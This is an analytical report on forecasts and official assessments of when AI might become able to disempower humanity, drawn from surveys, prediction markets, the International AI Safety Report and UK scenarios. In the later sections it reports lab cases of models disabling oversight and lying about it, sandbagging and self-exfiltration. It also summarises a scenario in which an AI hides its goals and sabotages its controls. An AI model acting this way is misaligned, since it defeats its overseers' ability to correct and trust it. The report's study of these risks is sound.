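Some surveys ask how likely AI is to cause a certain amount of harm by a certain year, rather than when it will reach a certain level of ability. LEAP ran such a survey between May 19 and June 10, 2026, defining a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports separate forecasts for a "slow" scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a "rapid" one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

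The institute had asked about catastrophes of the same size at its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. They included 30 AI experts who answered this question. The table gives the median chance of an AI catastrophe from both projects, with the 2022 figures as reported by Hadshar and the institute.

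| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (2026), if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP experts (2026), if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Tournament AI experts (2022) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

Turning LEAP's figures into one overall forecast would require the probability of each level of progress. An earlier LEAP question seemed to provide these probabilities, but it asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best description of events. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, titotal pointed out that a share is not a probability. Someone who answers 25% for rapid progress may think there is a one in four chance that the whole panel will choose that scenario, or may be certain that a quarter of the panel will choose it and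 be wrong. LEAP has since corrected the wording.

Estimates vary greatly with the size of the harm. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, most likely through errors in critical infrastructure or through cyberattacks. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that those experts saw a one in five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. That is 20 times LEAP's 1%, which covers a slightly shorter period, but the threshold for that 1% is far higher than five million deaths. The one in five also covers AI that gains the capabilities without using them.

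Very small probabilities are especially hard to measure. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction. The median answer was 5% when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. A reader of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asked whether experts' high estimates might also come from answering in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who had mostly formed a view beforehand, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. The tournament's briefing material may also have influenced the answers, because four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk that it listed were exactly 5%.

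### Why the two sides didn't converge

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not change each other's views much during the tournament's months of argument, even though participants could earn money for being persuasive. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

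Selection may explain some of the disagreement here too. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have cared more about the subject.

The two sides also disagreed about when AGI would arrive, but this explains little of their disagreement about risk. When the organizers told them in a follow-up survey to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, down from nine times, so most of the gap must come from what each side expects to happen after AGI exists. Skeptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely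 difficult, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down those in remote places. The other side replied that people would hand AI control of critical systems because it was efficient, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

Superforecasters' estimates in the tournament also varied widely with the definition of AGI. They gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a book on superintelligence, would say by 2050 that AGI existed, and a 74.8% chance that he would say so by 2100. In the follow-up, according to Hadshar and the institute, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. That question required cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation of the economy. About 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question and 78 answered the follow-up question, so the change of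 group may explain part of the difference.

Enough time has passed to score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. This gives little reason to trust the experts more about catastrophe, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and participants who did well were no more or less worried about the long term than those who did badly. LEAP's experts may also be underestimating AI, since a new model almost reached their end-of-2026 forecast for time horizons before the survey closed. The next tournament questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists, to which superforecasters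 gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

### Why 1% by 2030 doesn't rule out an early capability

LEAP's experts gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, assuming that AI by then is at least as good as the best humans at cognitive and physical work. This figure isn't necessarily a prediction that AI won't be capable of disempowering humanity by 2030, because the experts could assume AI that strong and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

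An invented forecast shows how this can happen. Suppose a forecaster makes these estimates:

- There is a 30% chance that AI will be capable of disempowering humanity by the end of 2030.
- If it is, there is a 20% chance that it will go on to take over.
- If it takes over, there is a 50% chance that it will kill more than a tenth of humanity.
- If it does, there is a 25% chance that the deaths will come before the end of 2030.

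The chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2030 is then 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.75%. A forecaster who gives the capability a 30% chance can still give catastrophe a lower chance than the LEAP experts did.

Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction only about a quarter of the time, though he expects about half of the people then alive to die on average. AI can also take control long before it kills people. If events moved at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the point of no return would come in late 2028 and the killing in spring 2032. LEAP would then have to record at the end of 2030 that no catastrophe had occurred, even though the point of no return had passed.

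This explanation works less well for later years. In the rapid world, AI has another 70 years after 2030 to take over, yet the median expert gives a catastrophe only a 10% chance by 2100. Those experts must mostly believe that AI won't try to take over, that people would stop it, or that a takeover wouldn't kill so many people. The 2100 figure therefore reflects their views about AI's motives and people's defenses much more than when they expect AI to be powerful enough to take over.

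### From survey answers to a capability date

None of these surveys asked when AI could take control if it tried. Estimating that date from an AGI forecast requires adding the lag between AGI and the ability to take control. AI Impacts asked about one such lag. Its median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years. If a takeover requires AI of that kind, these answers suggest a lag of perhaps 20 to 30 years. Lifland's median for the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence is only two years. Adding the longer lag to 2047 would put the capability around 2070, although adding medians can be misleading.

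AI could also become capable of disempowering humanity before 2047. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results argued that AI could kill everyone before anyone had seen a machine that could do every task. An AI doesn't need to be better than every human at cutting hair, for example, to take over. The survey is therefore compatible with this capability arriving decades after the survey's AGI date or some years before it.

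Forecasts of harm can sometimes provide a minimum for the chance that AI becomes capable of that harm. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years when discussing the safety leaders' survey. Since AI can't take over without being capable of it, his forecast implies at least a 35% chance that AI will have that capability within the same period.

The survey doesn't provide even a minimum. The median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and half of the answers were between 14% and 50%. But the question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of disasters such as nuclear war. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One didn't count any future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's kind of human no longer existed.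 Another asked how much control most of us have over our own time even now.

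## What do forecasting platforms and prediction markets say?

Unlike one-time surveys, forecasting websites let people change their answers at any time. On Metaculus, forecasters post probabilities and earn points for accuracy. On Manifold, they mostly bet play money called mana. In a yes-or-no market, a "yes" share pays 1 mana if the answer turns out to be yes, so people read a price of 0.13 as a 13% chance.

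Both sites have questions about when AGI will arrive and whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The capability to disempower humanity falls between these two events, so how relevant a forecast is depends heavily on the exact wording of the question.

### Two definitions of AGI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) asks for a single system that can do all of the following:

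- pass as human in a text conversation, to the standard of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

A public demonstration can settle the question, and so can a credible statement by the developer. If people disagree, three judges vote.

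None of these tests measures hacking, military strategy or long-term planning. The question might also stay open after a very capable AI exists. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of the video game and the requirement for a single system. AI companies have little reason to train their best models on an old game, or to keep SAT exams out of the training data. The forecast date therefore depends partly on when somebody chooses to run the tests.

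Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour test in which judges question it using text, images and audio, and try to expose it as a machine. It must also have expertise in many fields and enough skill with robots to assemble a model car from written instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes this definition as too strict, because an AI could do most remote work without any robotic skill, and too loose, because an AI could pass every test and still be unable to manage a long project or have a new scientific idea.

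The table shows how the median forecasts have changed. The figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the December 2024 date for general AI comes from 80,000 Hours, and the rest come from Metaculus.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| 2022 | – | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
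| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 4, 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 15, 2030 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast date for general AI moved about 25 years earlier. It has stayed between 2030 and 2033 since then, and the latest median is eleven days later than the one from February 2025.

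Metaculus dates were slow to reflect the shift toward earlier forecasts in early 2026. According to FutureSearch, every forecaster it tracked who revised a date between January and April moved it earlier. But in June, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI was eight months later than in October 2025, and the date for general AI was only four months earlier. Both dates then moved much earlier.

80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters considered the same definition of general AI, and their median estimate was a 25% chance that it would be developed by 2048.

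### Adding the time to superintelligence

The Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, written by the user casens, asks how long superintelligence would take to follow weakly general AI. The median forecast was 42 months in November 2024 and fell to 28 in Metaculus' figures for the second half of 2026. The middle 50% of the forecast runs from 8 months to almost 10 years. In July 2025, forecasters gave a 12% chance that it would take more than 50 years.

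The median forecast for weakly general AI is September 2027, and the median wait after that is 28 months. If the length of the wait doesn't depend on the starting date, the overall median is roughly 2032. Adding the two medians gives an earlier date, January 2030, but medians don't simply add up.

The same set of Metaculus figures put general AI, which must be able to assemble a model car, in November 2030. If superintelligence came in January 2030, it would arrive ten months before general AI. A date of 2032 avoids this contradiction but still combines the views of different people. About 1,800 forecasters had answered the question about weakly general AI, and only 357 had answered the one about the wait for superintelligence.

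Treating 2032 as the date of the capability to disempower humanity also assumes that a takeover requires superintelligence and nothing more.

### Questions about catastrophe

Metaculus's Ragnarök Question Series defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, used a similar threshold. The early 2025 figures below come from *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, which compared questions on both sites.

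| Question | Early 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a global catastrophe by 2100? | 33% | 35% (November 2025) |
| If so, will AI be the main cause? | 40% | 25% (June 2026) |
| If AI causes one, will the population fall by at least 95%? | 50% | 30% (June 2026) |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which fell from about 13% to 9%. Including the third row gives the chance that AI kills nearly everyone, which fell from about 7% to 3%. These figures are based on medians, and forecasters disagree widely. In early 2025, a quarter of them gave AI no more than a 15% chance of being the main cause of a catastrophe, and another quarter gave it at least 75%.

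An AI catastrophe in this series is one "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". A war in which people used AI weapons might count, even if no AI had taken control, but a takeover that killed no one would not.

Another question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), had a median forecast of 2% on Metaculus in October 2025, which has since fallen to 1%. A year earlier, the median was 1% but the mean was 13.2%. At least half of the forecasters must have answered 1% or less, so the others must have averaged about 25% or more. The median therefore does not reflect how worried a large minority was.

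Metaculus also asks when the last human will die if AI causes human extinction before 2300. In October 2025 the median answer was February 2046, with the middle half of the probability between 2033 and 2086. This is a rare crowd forecast of when extinction itself would happen, but only 71 people had answered. The date applies only if AI causes extinction, which most forecasters on the site consider very unlikely.

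A commenter on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* combined such figures into a forecast for this decade by multiplying five estimates: a 50% chance of weakly general AI by the beginning of 2027, a 48% chance of superintelligence within the next three years, a 50% chance of a bad outcome, a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, and a 40% chance that such a loss would lead to extinction. The product is 3.6%, but Metaculus forecasters at the time gave extinction from any cause a 1.4% chance by 2100. The commenter warned against taking the 3.6% seriously, partly because the steps were related and the true product was probably higher.

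### Headlines that promise more than the criteria test

Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* sounds like a question about AI taking over a government. It came from a Forecasting Research Institute study of which early signs would tell people most about the risk from AI. Any of several events would count as a "yes", including these:

- AI systems keep at least 1% of a country's people from using all or a significant part of their financial assets for a year.
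- AI systems keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy.
- AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months.

A bank's fraud-detection software could meet the first condition. According to the question, UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020, equal to more than 1% of the population, though those freezes might not have lasted a year. An automated system could therefore cause a "yes" resolution while doing what its owners wanted. Manifold's price was 34% with five traders, while 16 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had a median of 7.9% in January 2025.

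Other criteria exclude events that most people would expect them to cover. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* excludes incidents whose operators knew about the risk and ignored it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee sees evidence against Agent-4 and votes to keep using it, so even the death of everyone on Earth might not count under this rule. The market's prices implied a 36% chance of a qualifying disaster before 2050, but it had only eight traders.

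With so few traders, prices can be inconsistent. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found one Manifold market at 56% for an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029, and another at 55% for one killing at least 1,000. The first outcome can't be more likely than the second, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000.

### Betting on extinction

Suppose traders can bet on whether AI will kill everyone by 2035. A "yes" share costs 5 cents, a "no" share costs 95 cents, and the correct one pays $1. If the question were about an election, "yes" would be a bargain for a trader who thought it had a 20% chance, because the share would be worth 20 cents on average. But if AI kills everyone, the trader won't be alive to collect the $1.

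| | Humanity survives (80%) | AI kills everyone (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy "yes" | Lose 5 cents | Win $1 that nobody can collect |
| Buy "no" | Gain 5 cents | Lose 95 cents that nobody could have spent |

Only the middle column affects how much money a living trader has after 2035, and in that column "yes" always loses. The same is true for a trader who thinks extinction is 90% likely. If everyone traded purely for profit and could wait for the payout at no cost, the price of "yes" would fall to almost zero, whatever they believed about extinction.

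In practice, the price can stay too high because traders have to tie up their money for years. A trader who is sure that humanity will survive can buy "no" for 95 cents at the end of 2026 and earn 5 cents after about eight years. That is a return of around 0.6% a year, which almost any other investment would beat. The Manifold user Scrooge McDuck described both problems in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* and concluded that these markets work more like opinion polls. A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called them "mana-weighted polls", since people with more play money have more influence.

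In early 2025, Manifold's markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all priced between 12% and 13%. Traders may have believed that nearly all the danger would come before 2060, but they also had little reason to work out how the probability for 2060 should differ from the one for 2150. In June 2026, Accrue's *Manifold Creator* listed a similar market for 2100 at 14%, with 814 traders.

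Yudkowsky tried to avoid the payment problem with a market on extinction by 2030 that closes without a result in 2027, when Manifold returns the traders' stakes. Traders can still profit before then by buying "yes" and selling it at a higher price, so they are betting on what later traders will think. The price was 21% in September 2023, according to Manifold, and 13% in early 2025. Another user's market on much the same event was at only 5%. The difference could come from the unusual rules, or from Yudkowsky's market attracting people who share his views.

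For Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, the creator plans to ask experts in 2100 what probability people should have given in 2023 to an AI catastrophe before 2075. The price was 38%. Those experts will know that humanity survived, so they may underestimate how close it came to disaster. Caplan's bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn pay the pessimist in advance, which avoids the problem of collecting after a catastrophe but makes the terms depend on interest rates.

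Metaculus forecasters don't tie up money in bets, but the points they earn would be just as useless to them after extinction. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking commenter who recommended giving extinction the lowest possible probability, because nobody would be left to penalize the forecaster if it happened.

Questions about whether AI could disempower humanity are also hard to resolve. If an AI could take control but never tries, there may be no event that shows the answer was "yes". A platform could ask about a substitute, such as a test of hacking ability or a vote by experts, but forecasters would then be predicting that result instead of the capability itself.

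### Why a good record on benchmarks isn't enough

Platforms work better when a question has a public answer within a year or two, because forecasters can learn from their mistakes and traders don't have to wait decades for their money. *Open Thread 423* on the blog Astral Codex Ten announced MNX, an exchange where people can bet real money on AI test scores and the price of computing power.

Forecasters have a mixed record even on such questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covered a longer period, the previous 18 months, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders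 were slightly too optimistic.

This could mean that the platforms' AGI dates are too late, but it is weak evidence about whether their extinction figures are too low. Forecasters can predict a test score mostly by judging how fast AI is improving. To predict a takeover, they also have to judge what AIs will want and whether people can stop them, and they could be badly wrong about those even if they are right about the pace of improvement.

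AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that researchers still need to find out how much of this skill carries over to less ordinary questions, such as what would happen if some other event came first. Takeover forecasts depend on many such conditions, and no forecaster, human or AI, has a scored record on takeovers.

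## What have governments and international bodies said about timing?

Kokotajlo gave US senators a probability and a year for automated AI research. The main official assessments instead list the abilities an AI would need, describe several possible futures, or name warning signs.

The broadest assessment is a series of reports that world leaders requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The series began with the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), followed by the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and a second edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers for the second edition, but independent experts wrote it, and it doesn't necessarily represent any government's views. Neither full edition gives a year for a loss of control.

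The first edition uses "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. That could happen well before AI is capable of disempowering humanity. The edition notes that computer viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. Similarly, an AI that copied itself to thousands of servers might be impossible to remove but still far too weak to take over.

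### From "medium-term" to "uncertain"

The reports have become less specific about timing.

| Edition | When loss of control could happen | How likely experts think it is |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Experts debate whether capable enough AI agents will arrive "in the medium-term" | The likelihood of extreme failures is "highly contentious" |
| January 2025 | If progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out AI gaining the necessary abilities "in the next several years"; otherwise this is unlikely | For the next several years, some say implausible, some say likely, and some see a modest risk that deserves attention because it is so severe |
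| February 2026 | The timeline "remains uncertain" | Some say implausible; others say likely enough to deserve attention because it is so severe |

The 2025 statement comes closest to giving a date, though for AI gaining the abilities to disempower humanity rather than for disempowerment itself. The timing depends almost entirely on the pace of progress. Someone who gave extremely rapid progress a 20% chance should have put the chance of AI gaining these abilities within several years at not much more than 20%. But the 2025 edition described slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as all compatible with the evidence, and gave no probability for any of them. "Several years" is also vague and could mean 2028 or 2032.

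The second edition's section on loss of control drops both the condition and the period, but a separate chapter on AI's abilities by 2030 includes a relevant forecast. In a small study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. That rate of progress would be about a threefold speedup. Nine months after Bengio and colleagues published the forecast, METR estimated that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as before.

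Official documents also rely on one another. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that AI cannot yet cause a loss of control and that experts disagree about how likely one is. It cites the first edition for both points, so it isn't an independent assessment.

### What an AI would need

Bengio and colleagues name three things that would allow a loss of control:

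- AI has abilities that could undermine human control.
- It tends to use them in harmful ways.
- People deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm.

The first and third conditions together come close to the capability to disempower humanity, while the second concerns whether AI would use it. Official disagreement about the likelihood of loss of control is therefore partly about the technology and partly about AI's motives, as was the disagreement in the surveys of catastrophe.

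Their list includes an AI's ability to carry out long plans, deceive and persuade people, understand what people believe, evade oversight, and copy itself to new computers. It also includes situational awareness, such as recognizing a test. The 2025 list added cyberattacks, scientific research and the development of better AI. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough for loss of control and how strong each ability would have to be, which makes it hard to name a date. The AI Futures Model sets a required level of ability for an Automated Coder, but there is no agreed level for loss of control.

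According to the 2025 edition, the level of ability an AI would need to defeat oversight may also rise if oversight improves, and some of that oversight could come from other AIs. Veld's story about competing AIs depends on the same idea.

The second edition's evidence comes mostly from laboratory tests. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one experiment, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. But models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. For example, they couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. A real loss of control would also require them to combine several abilities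 over a long period.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Some of their evidence, all published before December 2025, is already out of date. They wrote that AI agents reliably failed on longer tasks, but AI has since completed the huge software projects that Greenblatt described, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face's systems. Neither development shows that AI could withstand a determined effort to shut it down, but their conclusion is now much weaker evidence about current systems than it was in February.

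The third condition depends on people's decisions. Bengio and colleagues break it down into how critical the systems around an AI are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to copy itself, but the same model with control of a cloud computing account has many. A government could therefore delay the danger without slowing AI progress, by keeping AI out of power grids or limiting its permissions, while a company in a hurry could bring the danger forward.

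The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has some data on this condition. It studied more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to other software and sorted them into five levels by how much autonomy they gave the AI. It found that from December 2024 to July 2025, new finance tools increasingly allowed AI to take actions such as transferring assets, rather than just reading data. The work appears in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

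### Official pictures of 2030

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) prepared four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Bengio and colleagues present all four as plausible.

| OECD scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which leveled off after 1960 |
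| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and handle longer tasks | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | The steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | A human-level remote worker that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

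Even the OECD's fastest scenario reaches only roughly human-level AI by 2030, with robots still mostly behind people at physical work. In that scenario, AI could become capable of a takeover by 2030 if many copies of a human-level AI would be enough. If a takeover requires superintelligence or a self-sufficient robot economy, AI would become capable of it after 2030 in every OECD scenario.

The UK's scenarios, published in June 2026, go further. Government Office for Science wrote five, based on three paths for AI's abilities.

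| UK scenarios | AI's cognitive ability | Role in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of tasks | Speeds research up but doesn't fully automate it |
| Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most tasks | Automates a large share, with diminishing returns |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all tasks | Automates research and sets off rapid self-improvement |

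Progress does not stall in any of the five scenarios. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at software engineering by 2030, so every scenario includes something like an Automated Coder. The scenarios differ mainly in what happens after that, which is also the main source of disagreement about the takeoff lag.

In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government, while China has nationalized its AI industry and is close behind. During training, the leading AI developed goals of resisting control and gaining influence, and its operators didn't notice. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. But the AI's deception makes such incidents look isolated, and the arms race gives people a reason to dismiss them. By 2030 it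 has significant control over critical systems and is secretly sabotaging work that could limit its autonomy. People still approve major decisions, but they struggle to understand the AI's recommendations and almost always accept them.

*Take-Off* has a plot similar to that of *AI 2027*, but it contains no takeover by 2030. It mentions catastrophe only in a short outlook to 2040, as something that "could" happen if the AI resorts to extreme measures to keep or gain power. In the most extreme case, this might threaten humanity's existence. The scenario leaves open whether people could still regain control in 2030.

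Transformation Economy describes a slower route to disempowerment, in which AIs generally do what their operators intend but people override them less and less. In the outlook to 2040, the Government Office for Science expects humans to lose more influence as they delegate more important decisions, even if the AIs remain secure. A government that monitored only for disobedient AI could miss this loss of influence.

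Take-Off's date is early compared with some forecasts but not others. Its description of AI nearly matches the AI Futures Project's definition of AGI, for which Kokotajlo's median in April 2026 was about mid-2029, so the UK's most extreme scenario was close to his central estimate when it came out. LEAP's experts gave their own version of AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039.

### How the UK scenarios have changed

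*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the Government Office for Science, drew on work in 2023 with more than 70 experts. In the scenario with the most advanced AI, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a large technology company announces what it calls AGI as 2030 approaches, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks and may be able to improve itself. It has passed the agreed safety checks, but evaluators worry that it behaves well only because it recognizes the tests.

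Some of the experts thought catastrophic outcomes by 2030 were implausible, while others thought the scenario plausible enough to plan for. The Government Office for Science gives no numbers for either group, so the second group could have meant a 1% chance or a 30% chance.

By 2026, the slowest of the new scenarios, Slow Burn, included some abilities from the fastest of the old ones. Its AI completes tasks in software and other easily checked fields that would take an experienced person days. It still struggles with open-ended work, so it falls short of the older scenario's AGI, but officials had clearly raised the minimum level of AI ability they expected by 2030.

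The fastest scenario is also more pessimistic in the new set. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety fell from 4 in Knife Edge to 1 in Take-Off, and global cooperation fell from 2 to 1. The Government Office for Science explains that it merged Knife Edge with another scenario, about unpredictable AI, which already scored 1 for safety, and that it wanted the scores to fit the story better. The lower scores therefore aren't good evidence that officials had come to think a loss of control more likely.

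### Why officials prefer scenarios

The Government Office for Science excludes estimates of likelihood from its scenarios. It distinguishes risk from uncertainty, and argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty. Forecasters would reply that a person can estimate a probability without being able to calculate it from data, as Carlsmith did. The office makes informal forecasts itself. It thinks AI will "likely" reach human-level ability, particularly in dangerous fields such as hacking, before anyone has a reliable way to make AI do what its operators intend. This forecast is about the order of events, which matters more than the year for some decisions.

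A better reason not to assign probabilities is that the scenarios assume no policy response from the UK government, so that officials can test possible responses against them. Other governments do act in the scenarios. In its earlier set, the Government Office for Science called it implausible that the UK would do nothing before 2030. A probability would therefore describe a world that nobody expects, and newspapers would probably still report it as a prediction.

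Readers also can't infer probabilities from the scenarios, because of how officials chose them. The 2023 team took five uncertainties, such as AI's abilities and the level of global cooperation, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. A scenario could be chosen because it was unusual, so Take-Off being one of the five doesn't mean it has a 20% chance of happening.

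The International AI Safety Report summarizes a field in which some experts consider loss of control implausible and others take it seriously, and a single median would hide that split. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for proof.

### What planners lose without probabilities

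Scenarios can show whether a policy would work in a given future, but not whether it is worth the cost. If a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage in Take-Off but achieve nothing in the other scenarios, it is worth buying only if Take-Off has more than a 2% chance. An official who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 10% would reach opposite decisions, and the scenarios can't be used to determine who is right.

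When the UK's health department adapted the scenarios, it treated highly capable AI as a basic assumption and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which it considered the most useful for testing its policies. That may be sensible, but another department could choose the two slower scenarios and plan for a different future. Giving the scenarios explicit probabilities would at least make that disagreement visible.

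Official assessments also take a long time to produce. The UK developed its first scenarios in 2023 but didn't publish them until April 2025. The first *International AI Safety Report* includes an added note about OpenAI's o3 model, because the company announced the model's test results after the experts had finished writing.

A Government Office for Science document cites METR's finding that the time horizon of the best models grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. Elsewhere, the document gives an older estimate of about seven months per doubling. Starting from 12 hours, horizons would reach a working month of 160 hours in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one.

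### Watching for warning signs

Governments can also tie their response to events instead of dates. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a non-governmental research report, describes several laws and rules that do this:

- California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report.
- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which the companies it covers have to assess and reduce.
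- Some AI companies have voluntarily committed to testing for abilities that could help an AI undermine human control.

These rules can work whether the danger arises in 2028 or 2050, and adopting them does not require agreement on timelines. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable.

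But a warning system needs a threshold, and the second edition says it is hard to determine how dangerous a model would have to be before safeguards should become mandatory. Tests are also becoming less reliable because models increasingly distinguish them from real use and exploit loopholes in them. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release, and the AIs most capable of causing a loss of control may also be the best at hiding that ability.

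A warning helps only if it comes early enough. If a government needs three years to build up its inspectors, laws and secure computing facilities, and the warning sign appears one year before AI becomes capable of taking over, the work has to begin two years before the sign. If the sign is the automation of coding, a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027* would leave too little time, but a lag of ten years would leave enough. Officials who rely on warning signs therefore don't need to predict when the danger will arrive, but they do need to predict how soon it will follow the warning. The 2025 edition warned that if progress is extremely rapid and AIs commonly hide their true goals, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time to prepare.

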